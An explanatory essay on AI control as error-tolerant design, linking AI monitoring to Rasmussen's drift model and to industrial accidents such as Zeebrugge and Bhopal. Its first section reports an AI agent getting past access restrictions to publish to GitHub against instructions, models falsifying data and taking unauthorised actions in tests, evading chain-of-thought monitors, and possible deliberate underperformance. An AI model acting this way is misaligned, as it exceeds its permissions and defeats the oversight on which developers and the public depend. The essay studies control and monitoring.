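# AI control as error-tolerant design when misalignment cannot be detected

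## Misalignment that tests may miss, and the idea of AI control

AI control is an approach to deploying AI models that does not depend on first showing that they are trustworthy. Its measures, such as limiting what a model can reach, watching what it does and reviewing samples of its work, are meant to keep a deployment safe even if the model deliberately works against them. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Kshitij Sachan and Fabien Roger introduced the idea in 2023 in *AI Control*. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this line of work as developing safety protocols robust to intentional subversion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes control a second line of defence in Google DeepMind's plans for very capable systems. If training fails to produce a model with acceptable goals, the system around the model should still prevent severe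 harm, much as a company guards against an employee it cannot vouch for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still calls the field nascent.

### Agents and what can go wrong with them

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model that someone has connected to tools (a browser, a company's files, a machine on which it can run code) and given a task with many steps. It chooses each step based on the result of the last. Earlier agents tended to stop when they hit an obstacle, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that did not stop.

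OpenAI had given the agent a public benchmark, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It told the agent to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the benchmark's instructions ask for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the agent followed those instead. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, then published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-setting entries.

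How much harm an AI agent can do depends a good deal on where it is deployed. Bengio and colleagues emphasize the systems it interacts with, the channels through which it can act, and its permissions. A customer service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to do harm than an agent with access to cloud computing.

What sort of failure was the GitHub episode? Shah and colleagues sort harms from AI partly by where the bad intent lies, if there is any. In misuse, a person directs the model to do harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker enlists it to attack a power company. A mistake has no bad intent behind it: an agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes an outage. Misalignment, in their scheme, is the case where the AI system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving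 confident answers that survive human scrutiny although the system has learned that they are wrong. (They also recognise structural risks, which arise among many parties with no single one at fault.)

"Knowingly" is an awkward word to apply to a machine, and Shah and colleagues concede that they use it very loosely. Misalignment can be defined more plainly as a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend and would reject. The GitHub episode is a borderline case by that definition. A careless employee might also follow the wrong one of two conflicting instructions, but carelessness is a less likely explanation for spending an hour getting past a barrier.

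The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, can drastically reduce the risk when there is no adversary. Honest errors should appear about as often in tests as in use, provided the tests resemble the use. Misaligned behaviour may appear less often in tests, because a model pursuing its own goal may behave well when bad behaviour would count against it. Fixing misalignment would not prevent misuse, either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that reliably does what its user asks is also more useful to a malicious user.

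Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. Developers train models by rewarding certain outputs, and the reward can be a poor stand-in for what they wanted. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. A model can also learn the wrong aim from good examples. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Until then, an observer could not have determined from the agent's behaviour whether it had learned to collect the coin or to go to that spot.

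### Why a clean test result does not settle the matter

A tester who never thought to move the coin would have passed that agent. Its fault would then have been a case of undetectable misalignment, meaning misalignment that the tests and inspections available at the time would not reveal. Better tools can make the same misalignment detectable later.

A little probability makes the difficulty exact. Let p be the chance, before any test, that a model is misaligned, and let q be the chance that a misaligned model would pass the test. Assume that an aligned model always passes. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned is

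pq / (1 − p + pq).

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned (p) and that a misaligned model has a 20% chance of passing a test (q). A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If misalignment is undetectable, q is 100%, and the chance stays at 10% no matter how many tests the model passes.

Real tests fall somewhere in between, but nobody knows q. OpenAI concedes that test conditions "will never perfectly match those they encounter in actual use". The company learned this from its long-running model, which behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Part of the reason was that many safety controls judge one action at a time, and a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to an outcome no one would approve. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added a monitor that follows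 the whole course of a task, and then restored limited access.

Small changes in test conditions can greatly affect how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's flagship model in September, describes an example. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and counted the runs in which it falsified data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, or about 1 in 590, but in none of 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do. An evaluator who had seen only those 20,000 runs, and treated them as independent, could have concluded with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1 in 6,700. That bound would have been statistically valid, but only for that wording of the prompt.

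The results of two sets of cybersecurity tests in the same document differed even more. OpenAI set very hard problems and planted forbidden targets nearby, to see whether a frustrated model would attack them. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort; Astra did so in none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then ran Astra through its own simulated exercises. Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often wrote that it might be in a simulation, so it may act differently elsewhere. But its score of zero on the first tests gave no sign of this behavior, and OpenAI itself warns that such a score does not show that the model would respect every boundary in real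 settings.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Tests of behaviour may miss misalignment, so an obvious next step is to look at how the model arrives at its behaviour. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read this text for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

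The record is fragile because the model itself produces it. The model may do part of the work internally without recording it. Training can also make the record less reliable. Shah and colleagues caution that if developers use a monitor's findings as a training signal, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour rather than stop it.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, Astra, showed a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is the extent to which monitoring can detect a model's misaligned behaviour. OpenAI measures it by the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch when they see only the written reasoning, only the actions, or everything. Astra has more control over what it writes than earlier models, writes less that would give misbehaviour away, and can accomplish much more without writing any reasoning.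 The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* pointed out from the same document that monitors that see everything also did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol across most output lengths. OpenAI uses this kind of monitor in production.

It is somewhat reassuring that Astra evaded monitors mostly in tests where OpenAI had pushed it to do so, and that the company saw no sign of secret reasoning hidden in innocent text. Monitors also don't need access to the reasoning to catch many kinds of highly destructive action, because the action is incriminating enough. Quieter failures are harder to judge. If a model does poor work on safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. Written reasoning was the best available way to tell an honest error from misalignment, but it is becoming less reliable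 for this.

OpenAI still released the model, arguing that it is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more likely to respect restrictions. Part of its evidence is a simulation in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each took the next turn in 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company. Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73. OpenAI judged misalignment in the simulation by reading the chain of thought, so a model that writes less incriminating reasoning could collect fewer flags without behaving any better. The published figures do not show how much of the drop this explains, if any. It probably does not explain all of the improvement, because Astra also did better in realistic office tasks scored on outcomes such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data. There, the rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. The improvement seems real,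 but it has been shown only for misalignment that tests can find.

It is uncertain whether the trend will continue. OpenAI says that if later models decline in the same way, it would probably soon be significantly less confident that its current monitoring can detect many forms of misaligned behaviour. Some outside experts worry about the models' architecture. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can do more of their processing internally by running the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several of these experts were less worried about the effect on Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would follow it until models reasoned in ways completely opaque to people. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes.

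### Present, possible, or not ruled out

Arguments about misalignment often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The claim that a particular model is misaligned needs evidence about that model, such as a pattern of behaviour that honest error cannot explain. The claim that misalignment is possible needs only an example of training producing it, and the coin experiment provides one. The claim that misalignment cannot be ruled out is mostly about the testers, whose tools cannot exclude it in the model they are about to deploy.

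The case for AI control depends only on the claim that misalignment cannot be ruled out. A developer who believes its model is almost certainly aligned can still have reason to limit the model's permissions, just as a bank that trusts its cashiers still counts the tills. People who disagree sharply about how likely misalignment is can therefore agree on the precautions.

Hardly any fault can be ruled out, and a developer that guarded against every possible one would never ship a product. How much to spend guarding against misalignment depends on what the model could do if it were misaligned. A small doubt is more tolerable about a chatbot that recommends recipes than about an agent that controls a data centre. But knowing that misalignment cannot be ruled out doesn't establish how likely it is, or how much monitoring is enough. Someone has to choose the amount, usually at a company with a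 commercial incentive to keep its product fast and cheap.

The Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued from the records of industrial disasters that pressure to save money and effort gradually moves everyday work toward the limit beyond which accidents happen. He wanted people working near that limit to be able to see it and to get practice in coping there, and he held that safety depends on how much room a system leaves for recovery. His remedy is hard to apply to undetectable misalignment, because people cannot see the fault and may not know how near the limit they are. This raises the question of whether a system can be kept safe by catching or undoing the effects of a fault that nobody can see.

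## How competitive pressure moves work toward the safety boundary

Rasmussen's explanation of industrial disasters starts from the fact that people rarely follow rules to the letter. Whoever writes an instruction can't foresee everything that will come up on the job, and usually has one task in mind, while the person doing the work has several to manage. Civil servants can disrupt their office without walking out by obeying every rule. Even in nuclear power plants, where procedures are strict, researchers have repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, which Rasmussen considered quite rational given their workload and deadlines. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, but that person was often following an established practice that had caused no trouble until then.

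### A space with three boundaries

Rasmussen wanted to model the forces that shape established practice. He pictured work as movement within a space where each position is one way of doing the job. In an invented example, a hospital ward requires two nurses to check every injection. They can check each dose together at the bedside, or one can prepare a tray of doses for the other to look over. On a busy night, one can sign for a check after only glancing at the dose.

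Three boundaries enclose the space. If the ward crosses the boundary of economic failure, the hospital can't afford to run it. If it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload, the nurses can't keep up, or they leave. The third is the safety boundary, which Rasmussen called the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. Beyond it, people can no longer keep the work from causing an accident.

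Conditions change from day to day, so people keep trying slightly different ways of working. Rasmussen compared these local experiments to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. On their own, they would not move the ward's practice in any particular direction. But nurses notice which variations save effort, and management tells them which save money, so those variations are more likely to become habits. Saving effort moves practice away from an unacceptable workload, and saving money moves it away from economic failure. Together, these pressures tend to move practice toward the safety boundary, even if nobody on the ward decides to take a risk.

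The nurses also don't know exactly where the safety boundary is, so they act on where they think it is. Rasmussen drew this perceived boundary inside the real one and called the distance between them the error margin. With a wide margin, a nurse can do less than her colleagues consider acceptable without harming a patient. A safety campaign can help maintain the margin, but only while it continues, because the opposing pressure doesn't stop.

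The diagram is simpler than any real workplace. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) notes that it seems to treat the state of a whole system as a single point. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reproduces another of Rasmussen's diagrams, in which several actors migrate more or less independently. That version is closer to his argument, because where the boundary lies for one person can depend on what others have done. For example, the nurses may only glance at a dose because the pharmacy has checked it, while the pharmacy has cut its checks because it expects the nurses to look again.

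### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The official British summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193, five more than the formal investigation had confirmed in 1987.

In his diagram of the causes, Rasmussen looks beyond the failure to close the doors to decisions made much earlier by people who were nowhere near the ship that evening. The shipyard had added equipment, which made the ship heavier. Truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and passenger management let too many people aboard. All of this reduced the ship's stability. Operations management had also transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different from the one at Calais, so the crew had to change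 the way they docked. The same managers put the crew under time pressure. The crew worked out their own routines and came to rely on unsafe rules of thumb.

Someone selling tickets could not know how far the shipyard had already reduced the ship's stability. A few dozen extra passengers might be harmless on one ship and dangerous on another, depending on decisions another department had made, perhaps years earlier. Rasmussen observed that after a ship capsizes, an analyst can easily show how such decisions combined. The people making them one at a time, each with a schedule to keep, very likely could not have foreseen the combined effect.

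He also said they were all trying to save money within their own part of the business. The diagram is weaker evidence for this than for his claim that nobody could see the whole. It shows which decisions combined but not how much money any of them saved, and a berth or stability analysis can be badly designed for reasons other than saving money.

If Rasmussen is right, some other slip would very likely have caused an accident later even if the crew had closed the doors that evening, because the ship would still have been overloaded and unstable and the crew still hurried. He also doubted that outside bodies would have stepped in. He concluded from his study of tanker and ferry accidents that the depressed shipping market of the 1980s had left insurers and national administrations "neutralised by competition". Shipowners also had influence over the classification societies, which certify that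 ships are sound.

### Why safeguards decay together

Because any person or part can fail, hazardous industries normally use defence in depth, installing several safeguards so that one failure alone does not cause an accident. This should also protect against drift, since if one department uses up its margin, the next safeguard should still hold.

Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, called this a fallacy unless management takes special care. He compared running a plant with driving through Paris in the rush hour. A driver who makes a mistake sees the effect at once and corrects it, which is why most drivers survive. In a plant with several safeguards, a technician can leave one disconnected and the plant keeps running as before, so the error goes unnoticed until something else goes wrong.

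The danger from such errors depends heavily on how long they last. Suppose that a plant has three safeguards and that each is out of action, at random, for one day a year. The chance that all three are out on a given day is (1/365)³, or about 1 in 49 million. If they fail just as often but nobody notices for three months, each is out of action a quarter of the time, and the chance that all three are out is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Rasmussen therefore expected more benefit from shortening the life of hidden errors than from making errors rarer.

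Even 1 in 64 may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A company that needs to save money is likely to look for savings on all of them in the same year. The savings are also easier to see than the loss of protection. A successful safety programme has no visible results, so Rasmussen expected it to be among the first things an organisation under economic pressure would cut. He was unconvinced by an argument, made in the American nuclear industry in the 1980s, that smooth production is a good indicator of safety. A plant must run smoothly to be safe, but a plant with all its safeguards switched off may also run smoothly until it needs one of them.

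### Bhopal

This is close to what happened at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, the main safeguards were a refrigeration system, a scrubber and a flare. The refrigeration system was meant to keep the liquid cold so that any reaction with water or other contaminants would be slow. The scrubber was meant to neutralise gas that escaped from the tanks, and the flare was meant to burn it.

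On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, shows how little warning there was. At 11 pm an operator noticed that the pressure in the tank was higher than usual, but still within its working range. By 12:15 am it was rising fast. The operator went to the tank and heard rumbling inside it and a screech from the safety valve. About 40 tonnes of toxic vapour escaped while the refrigeration system, the scrubber and the flare were all out of service. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates of more than 16,000.

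The reasons were different in each case. *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, a page on a campaign site hostile to the company, quotes the company's own report. According to the report, staff had put the scrubber on standby on 23 October, after the unit that made methyl isocyanate shut down, and had taken the flare out of service for maintenance. The liquid in the tank was at 15 to 20°C when it should have been at about 0°C, and the company conceded that the lower temperature would have left considerably more time to respond. The refrigeration unit had no coolant because the plant had drained it for use elsewhere, according to FABIG's *Union Carbide India Ltd (UCIL), Bhopal, India, 02 December 1984*.

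When the production unit shut down, 183,000 pounds of the chemical, about 83 tonnes, were still on the site, though running a scrubber for an idle unit might have seemed unnecessary. SINTEF describes a theory by the organisational researcher Scott Snook that fits the scrubber well. In Snook's account, designers write safety rules for the rare moments when the parts of a system depend closely on one another. The rules seem needlessly strict the rest of the time, so people replace them with local practices that work in ordinary conditions but fail in those rare moments.

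*The export of hazardous industries in 2015* links the lapsed safeguards, including the refrigeration, to management cutbacks at a plant that was losing money. The cutbacks also reduced staffing, pay and training. Competition had also helped bring the hazard to Bhopal. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, the authorities first approved the plant only for mixing pesticide from imported ingredients, and competitive pressure then led the company to make raw materials itself. The flare is a less clear case, since profitable plants also take equipment down for maintenance. The refrigeration fits Rasmussen's account best, because the plant saved money by doing without it and for a while there was no apparent harm.

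There is no generally accepted explanation of how the water got in. The IChemE summary leaves open whether the cause was a mistake in isolating the pipes or sabotage. The answer matters a great deal for assigning blame but less for judging the safeguards, because cold storage slows the reaction whether a worker let the water in by accident or on purpose.

### Is drift only visible afterwards?

A sceptic can say that Rasmussen inferred a migration only from decisions that happened to precede accidents. Any disaster can be traced back to a series of earlier decisions. The same departments presumably made many other savings that did no harm, and those don't appear in an accident diagram.

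The safety researcher Sidney Dekker accepts part of this. He writes that failed defences are easy to find afterwards but hard for insiders to recognise as failures beforehand. But in *Why we need new accident models*, he also describes a case where much of the evidence for drift predates the accident. In 2000 Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific after a mechanism in its tail failed. The mechanism had a nut that moved up and down a long screw, and without enough grease the nut's threads would wear away. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 the schedule changed to once every eight months, which for Alaska Airlines meant about 2,550 flight hours.

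A separate check, which measured wear in the threads, became rarer in the same way. The manufacturer had recommended it every 3,600 hours, but by 1996 the airline was doing it about every 9,550. At the last check, in 1997, the wear was exactly at the permitted limit. Staff tested again over the following days, got a better reading and returned the aircraft to service. None of the extensions broke a rule, and the regulator agreed to the longer gaps between wear checks.

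Dekker attributes the pattern to an imbalance in feedback. An airline that greases a part less often can immediately measure the time and money it saves, but it cannot easily measure how much safety it has given up. Each uneventful landing makes the longer interval seem safe. That interval then becomes the norm, and the next extension looks small by comparison.

The intervals did grow longer, but the idea that they were heading toward a crash may come from hindsight. Airlines could have extended many other intervals just as far with no ill effect, and the original 300 hours may have been overcautious. To find out, researchers would need to compare the aircraft that crashed with similar aircraft that didn't, which they can't do with a single case. Dekker also says that all open systems are continually adrift within their safety limits. If he is right, finding drift in the history of an accident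 does not explain why that organisation had the accident and others did not. The best evidence that this drift was dangerous is that the manufacturer had learned, after only a year of flights, that the threads were wearing much faster than predicted, and the intervals were still extended.

Researchers have also built a computer simulation from Rasmussen's model, and it reproduces the behaviour he described in a variety of scenarios. The simulation shows that the pressures he named are enough to produce drift if they work as he supposed, which answers the complaint that the model is only a picture. It can't show that they work that way in a real company.

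### A boundary that is hard to measure

The safety boundary model is hard to prove wrong because it can be fitted to any outcome. Nobody can say exactly where the boundary is before an accident, and afterwards it is easy to assume that it was wherever the organisation was operating.

Movement toward the safety boundary is hard to measure even where data are plentiful. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) looks at software systems, whose operators record a great deal. Many of the most useful signals are shares of a whole, such as the share of a team's effort spent on new features. When that share rises, the share spent on everything else must fall, and standard methods of spotting anomalies can confuse a harmless trade-off with a build-up of risk. The software also keeps changing, so a model of normal behaviour may be out of date before the rare event it was meant to predict.

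Rasmussen thought a large part of the problem was that the boundary is hard to see. If people could see their distance from it as easily as they see their costs, they would have less reason to drift toward it. This argument is reasonable and underlies his remedy, but it doesn't give an investigator a way to measure the distance.

People can also see a warning clearly and carry on. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study SINTEF summarises, found that they followed the formal rules in each case, and that each review ended with a decision to accept the risk and fly again. Drift at NASA happened through a series of these reviews, held under pressure to keep launching, which made known damage seem normal and acceptable.

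### Organisations that seem to resist

Some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run dangerous technology for years with remarkably few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, and their record is evidence against the view that drift is inevitable. The researchers credit, among other things, overlapping roles that let colleagues catch one another's mistakes and an ability to reorganise on the spot when conditions change.

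SINTEF doubts that the lesson carries over to most companies. The organisations in the best-known study, published by Todd LaPorte and Paula Consolini in 1991, had abundant resources for preventing catastrophe and no market competition, so they avoided much of the pressure that causes drift in Rasmussen's model. They resisted drift under operational strain, such as landing aircraft on a moving deck, but this is not evidence that most companies, including AI developers, can resist it under the commercial pressure they face.

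A study of nuclear power plants by the sociologist Mathilde Bourrier helps show what resistance requires. At one French plant, maintenance workers regularly ran into situations that the procedures didn't cover, and the people authorised to change the procedures weren't available, so the workers made their own adjustments. They kept unofficial tolerances, somewhat looser than the formal ones, in personal notebooks and taught them to trainees. Upper management knew very little about this. At two American plants, workers followed the rules strictly. SINTEF warns against attributing the difference to national character. At Diablo Canyon in California, engineers were on hand to revise a procedure when a worker had a problem with it. At North Anna in Virginia, foremen had the authority to start a revision and enough time to see to it.

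Bourrier studied whether people followed rules, not whether they had accidents, so her findings don't establish that the American plants were safer. They do suggest that the gap between rules and practice depends on whether an organisation pays someone to close it. Diablo Canyon's staffing made it very expensive to run, but both American plants were available to generate power more of the time than the French one, which may have offset some of the expense.

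## What Rasmussen meant by error tolerance

Rasmussen did not expect stricter enforcement to stop drift, since many departures from the rules are sensible. He recommended paying attention to how people behave near the safety boundary instead of holding them to a preplanned path. In 1997 he discussed four ways of doing this and had serious reservations about two of them.

### Four remedies

Rasmussen thought people would very likely adapt to the most obvious remedy, a wider margin between normal work and the point where they lose control, and use up the extra room. The invented hospital ward, where two nurses check every injection, could widen its margin by stocking weaker doses so that a mix-up does less harm. If the nurses used up that margin, safety would depend on the recovery zone, which is the room people have to regain control after something starts to go wrong. If a redesign narrows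 that zone or makes the loss of control more abrupt, it can leave people less safe than before.

Safety campaigns work only while they last, though Rasmussen granted that such efforts had helped bring industrial safety to a high level. He thought further progress would probably require changes to whatever shapes behaviour in each workplace.

The other two remedies, which go together, are to make the boundary visible to the people doing the work and to give them a chance to learn to cope there. Rasmussen called this the most promising general approach. People will adapt no matter what their managers do, and they adapt better if they can see the real limit. This approach may also save money, since working close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping an excessive margin, which pressure is likely to erode in unpredictable ways.

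On the ward, a manager could post a daily count of the injections that had a proper second check, so that nurses could see how far their practice had slipped. Nurses could also practice responding to an overdose on a training dummy, to learn what to do in the first few minutes after a mistake.

Engineers have to find the boundary before they can display it. This is easiest in nuclear and chemical plants, where they must produce a risk analysis before society accepts a new design. The analysis rests on assumptions, such as that staff test a certain valve every month. Rasmussen wanted engineers to state these assumptions openly so that staff could use them as limits once the plant was running. If the last valve test was six weeks ago, the plant no longer meets the conditions under which engineers judged it safe. He wrote that finding the boundary was still a research problem for less structured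 work. His preferred remedy is therefore most practical where people already understand the hazard well.

### Why he did not want to eliminate errors

Rasmussen and Vicente (1989) argued in *Coping with human errors through system design* that designers should control the effects of errors rather than try to eliminate them. They reasoned that errors are not random and that neither better training nor a perfect interface could remove them. Some errors come from interference between habits or rules. For example, a driver in a hired car who switches on the wipers when she means to signal is following a habit that works in her own car. Other errors come from the way people learn.

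Rasmussen returned to the subject of learning in two 1990 papers, *The role of Error in Organizing Behavior* and *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents*. Someone acquiring a skill tries to do the task faster or with less effort, and learns the limits by occasionally exceeding them. A typist who never hits a wrong key, for example, could probably type faster. These small experiments produce expertise as well as drift, so a designer who suppressed them all would also suppress the learning.

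Rasmussen also doubted that errors are a distinct kind of behaviour. He quotes L. W. Rigby, who studied human reliability in the manufacture of nuclear weapons and defined an error as an action that falls outside some limit of acceptability. Whether an act is an error therefore depends on who sets the limit. A nurse who only glances at a dose has made an error under the hospital's rule book, but not under the standards of a ward that has worked that way for years.

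The case for allowing errors so that people can learn from them applies only to errors with limited consequences. Rasmussen distinguished hazards partly by how much experience a society can gather about them. Employers can count everyday workplace injuries and see whether the number falls. After a hotel fire or an air crash, engineers can study what happened and improve the next design. The acceptable time between nuclear meltdowns is so long that designers have to rely on prediction instead of waiting to learn from an accident.

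### The conditions for recovery

In the 1990 papers, Rasmussen held that people can work reliably only if their errors are observable and reversible, and if local aims such as speed do not override critical aims such as safety.

Rasmussen's interest in observability came from control engineering. An open-loop controller follows a plan made in advance and can cope only with disturbances the planner predicted, whereas a closed-loop controller measures the result and corrects its course. He wanted safety management to be closed-loop, and warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". The measurement also has to be comparable with the aim. For example, ward staff who know only how many injections they gave last night cannot tell how many were dangerous.

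An error is reversible only if there is a way to restore the earlier state and someone available who knows how to do it and is allowed to. The requirement that safety take priority covers a different failure, in which people see the error and could undo it but choose not to. Suppose an online shop discovers a fault in its customer records during its biggest sale of the year. It could restore yesterday's copy, but the site would be down for an hour. A manager judged on the day's sales may decide to wait. Rasmussen distinguished whether decision-makers *can* control a hazard from whether they *will*, and asked whether management was willing to pay to maintain its defences.

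These conditions also imply a limit on time. Let W be the recovery window, the time between a harmful act and the point at which its effects can no longer be reversed. Recovery is possible only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to undo < W.

Suppose an office copies its files every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. An employee deletes a contract by mistake. Twelve days later a colleague looks for it, spends an hour confirming that it is gone, and restores it in half an hour. Recovery is complete a little over 12 days after the deletion, and the window for it is nearly 30 days, so the error is survivable. The colleague doesn't have to find out whether the employee pressed the wrong key or a program misbehaved. If nobody had looked for the contract for five weeks, the last copy would have been gone too. If the employee had written and deleted the contract on the same afternoon,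 there would have been no copy and therefore no window for recovery.

Suppose an engineer accidentally posts a secret manufacturing formula on a public website. She notices within five minutes, decides what to do in one and takes the page down in two. Eight minutes is a fast response, but a competitor downloaded the page after three, before she had noticed the mistake. Taking the page down can't make the formula secret again. Similarly, OpenAI quickly closed its agent's GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method.

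The engineer's case shows that a quick response helps only if the window is long enough, and that she may not know its length until it has closed. Design can make such mistakes easier to correct. A website that held every post for an hour before publishing it would have given her plenty of time to cancel. If she had leaked a password instead of a formula, she could have changed it and made the competitor's copy worthless.

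Average response time is also the wrong way to judge recovery. Suppose a team has six hours to reverse an error and takes four on average to notice it, decide what to do and undo it. If one response in ten takes longer than six hours, perhaps because the error happens at night, the team will fail to recover from a tenth of its errors.

### Prevention, fault tolerance, fail-safe design and defence in depth

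Engineers have several other ways of dealing with mistakes and breakdowns that are easy to confuse with error tolerance. An old problem in aircraft design helps to distinguish them. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis wanted to know why pilots who had just landed often retracted the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps. Stanton recounts in *Human error identification in human–computer interaction* that designers had put identical switches for the gear and flaps side by side. Chapanis blamed the designers and proposed separating the controls and making them easy to tell apart, which is now standard practice.

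This is error prevention, which makes the mistake less likely but doesn't help a pilot who still reaches for the wrong switch. An error-tolerant cockpit would warn him at once that the wheels were about to fold and wait a few seconds so he could move the switch back. Half a century after Chapanis's work, Stanton wrote that the idea of designing error-tolerant devices was only beginning to gain credence.

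Fault tolerance is the ability to keep working after a component breaks. An aircraft with a second hydraulic pump can still raise its wheels if the first pump fails. That is valuable in the air, but if the pilot mistakenly gives the command to raise the wheels on the runway, the second pump would raise them just as dependably.

A fail-safe device goes to a harmless state when it breaks. Designers could fit the landing gear with a lock that needs electricity to release, so that a power failure on the runway leaves the wheels down. Nobody has to notice the failure or decide what to do, which is a great advantage over error tolerance. But this works only if a harmless state exists, and an aircraft in flight can't stop the way a train usually can.

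Defence in depth may include all of these, but it can also hide errors. If a second safeguard silently catches a pilot's mistake, he has no reason to change unless the airline tells him about it.

Rasmussen thought recovery was the right strategy for only some hazards. In a chemical plant with a stable design, engineers can work out the path an accident would take and put barriers along it to stop the accident after it has begun. Where the path depends on circumstances, as when a ferry capsizes, he held that protection has to come from removing the causes. One plant may need both approaches. An automatic shutdown protects the public if something goes wrong, but each shutdown halts production, so the company also takes great care to prevent the small errors that would trigger one.

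### When people spend the margin

Rasmussen had doubts about wider margins because of what traffic researchers call risk compensation, the tendency of people to behave less cautiously once a safety measure protects them. One of his examples was radar, which lets a ship's captain detect other vessels in fog. The captain could use it to stay further away from them, or to keep up his speed in weather that would once have forced him to slow down. If he keeps up his speed, the shipowner gets faster deliveries but the passengers are little or no safer.

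They may even be worse off. Suppose a car starts to skid on a certain bend at 60 km/h and its driver takes the bend at 50. New tyres raise that skidding speed to 80, and he now drives at 70. He still has a margin of 10 km/h, so he may be no more likely to skid. But the energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so if he does lose control, the car hits the barrier with almost twice the energy (70²/50² = 1.96).

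Researchers disagree about what people hold constant when they compensate. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep their perceived risk stable. D. H. Taylor thought that drivers keep their arousal constant and speed up when the road becomes too undemanding, and he concluded that traffic safety is hard to improve beyond a certain limit. Rasmussen thought that people stay close to the point of losing control and judge where it is by how the car or machine responds. He considered it unlikely that anything as abstract as risk guides them from moment to moment. His view suggests that people will compensate most for improvements they can feel.

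Anti-lock brakes are a good test because drivers can feel them working. They stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, and they had shown significant safety advantages in trials. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested Wilde's theory, which predicted that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run because they do not change how much risk drivers accept. The study randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without the brakes. Otherwise, cautious drivers might have chosen the safer cars and skewed the comparison.

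The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The taxis with anti-lock brakes did not have fewer accidents overall. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including driving less attentively because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

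Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of drivers who chose their own cars. The link between the behaviour and the accidents is less certain, because the researchers recorded the behaviour at least a year after the accident data ended. Taxi drivers are also unusual in that they earn more by completing more trips, so they have more reason than most motorists to use a safety margin to drive faster.

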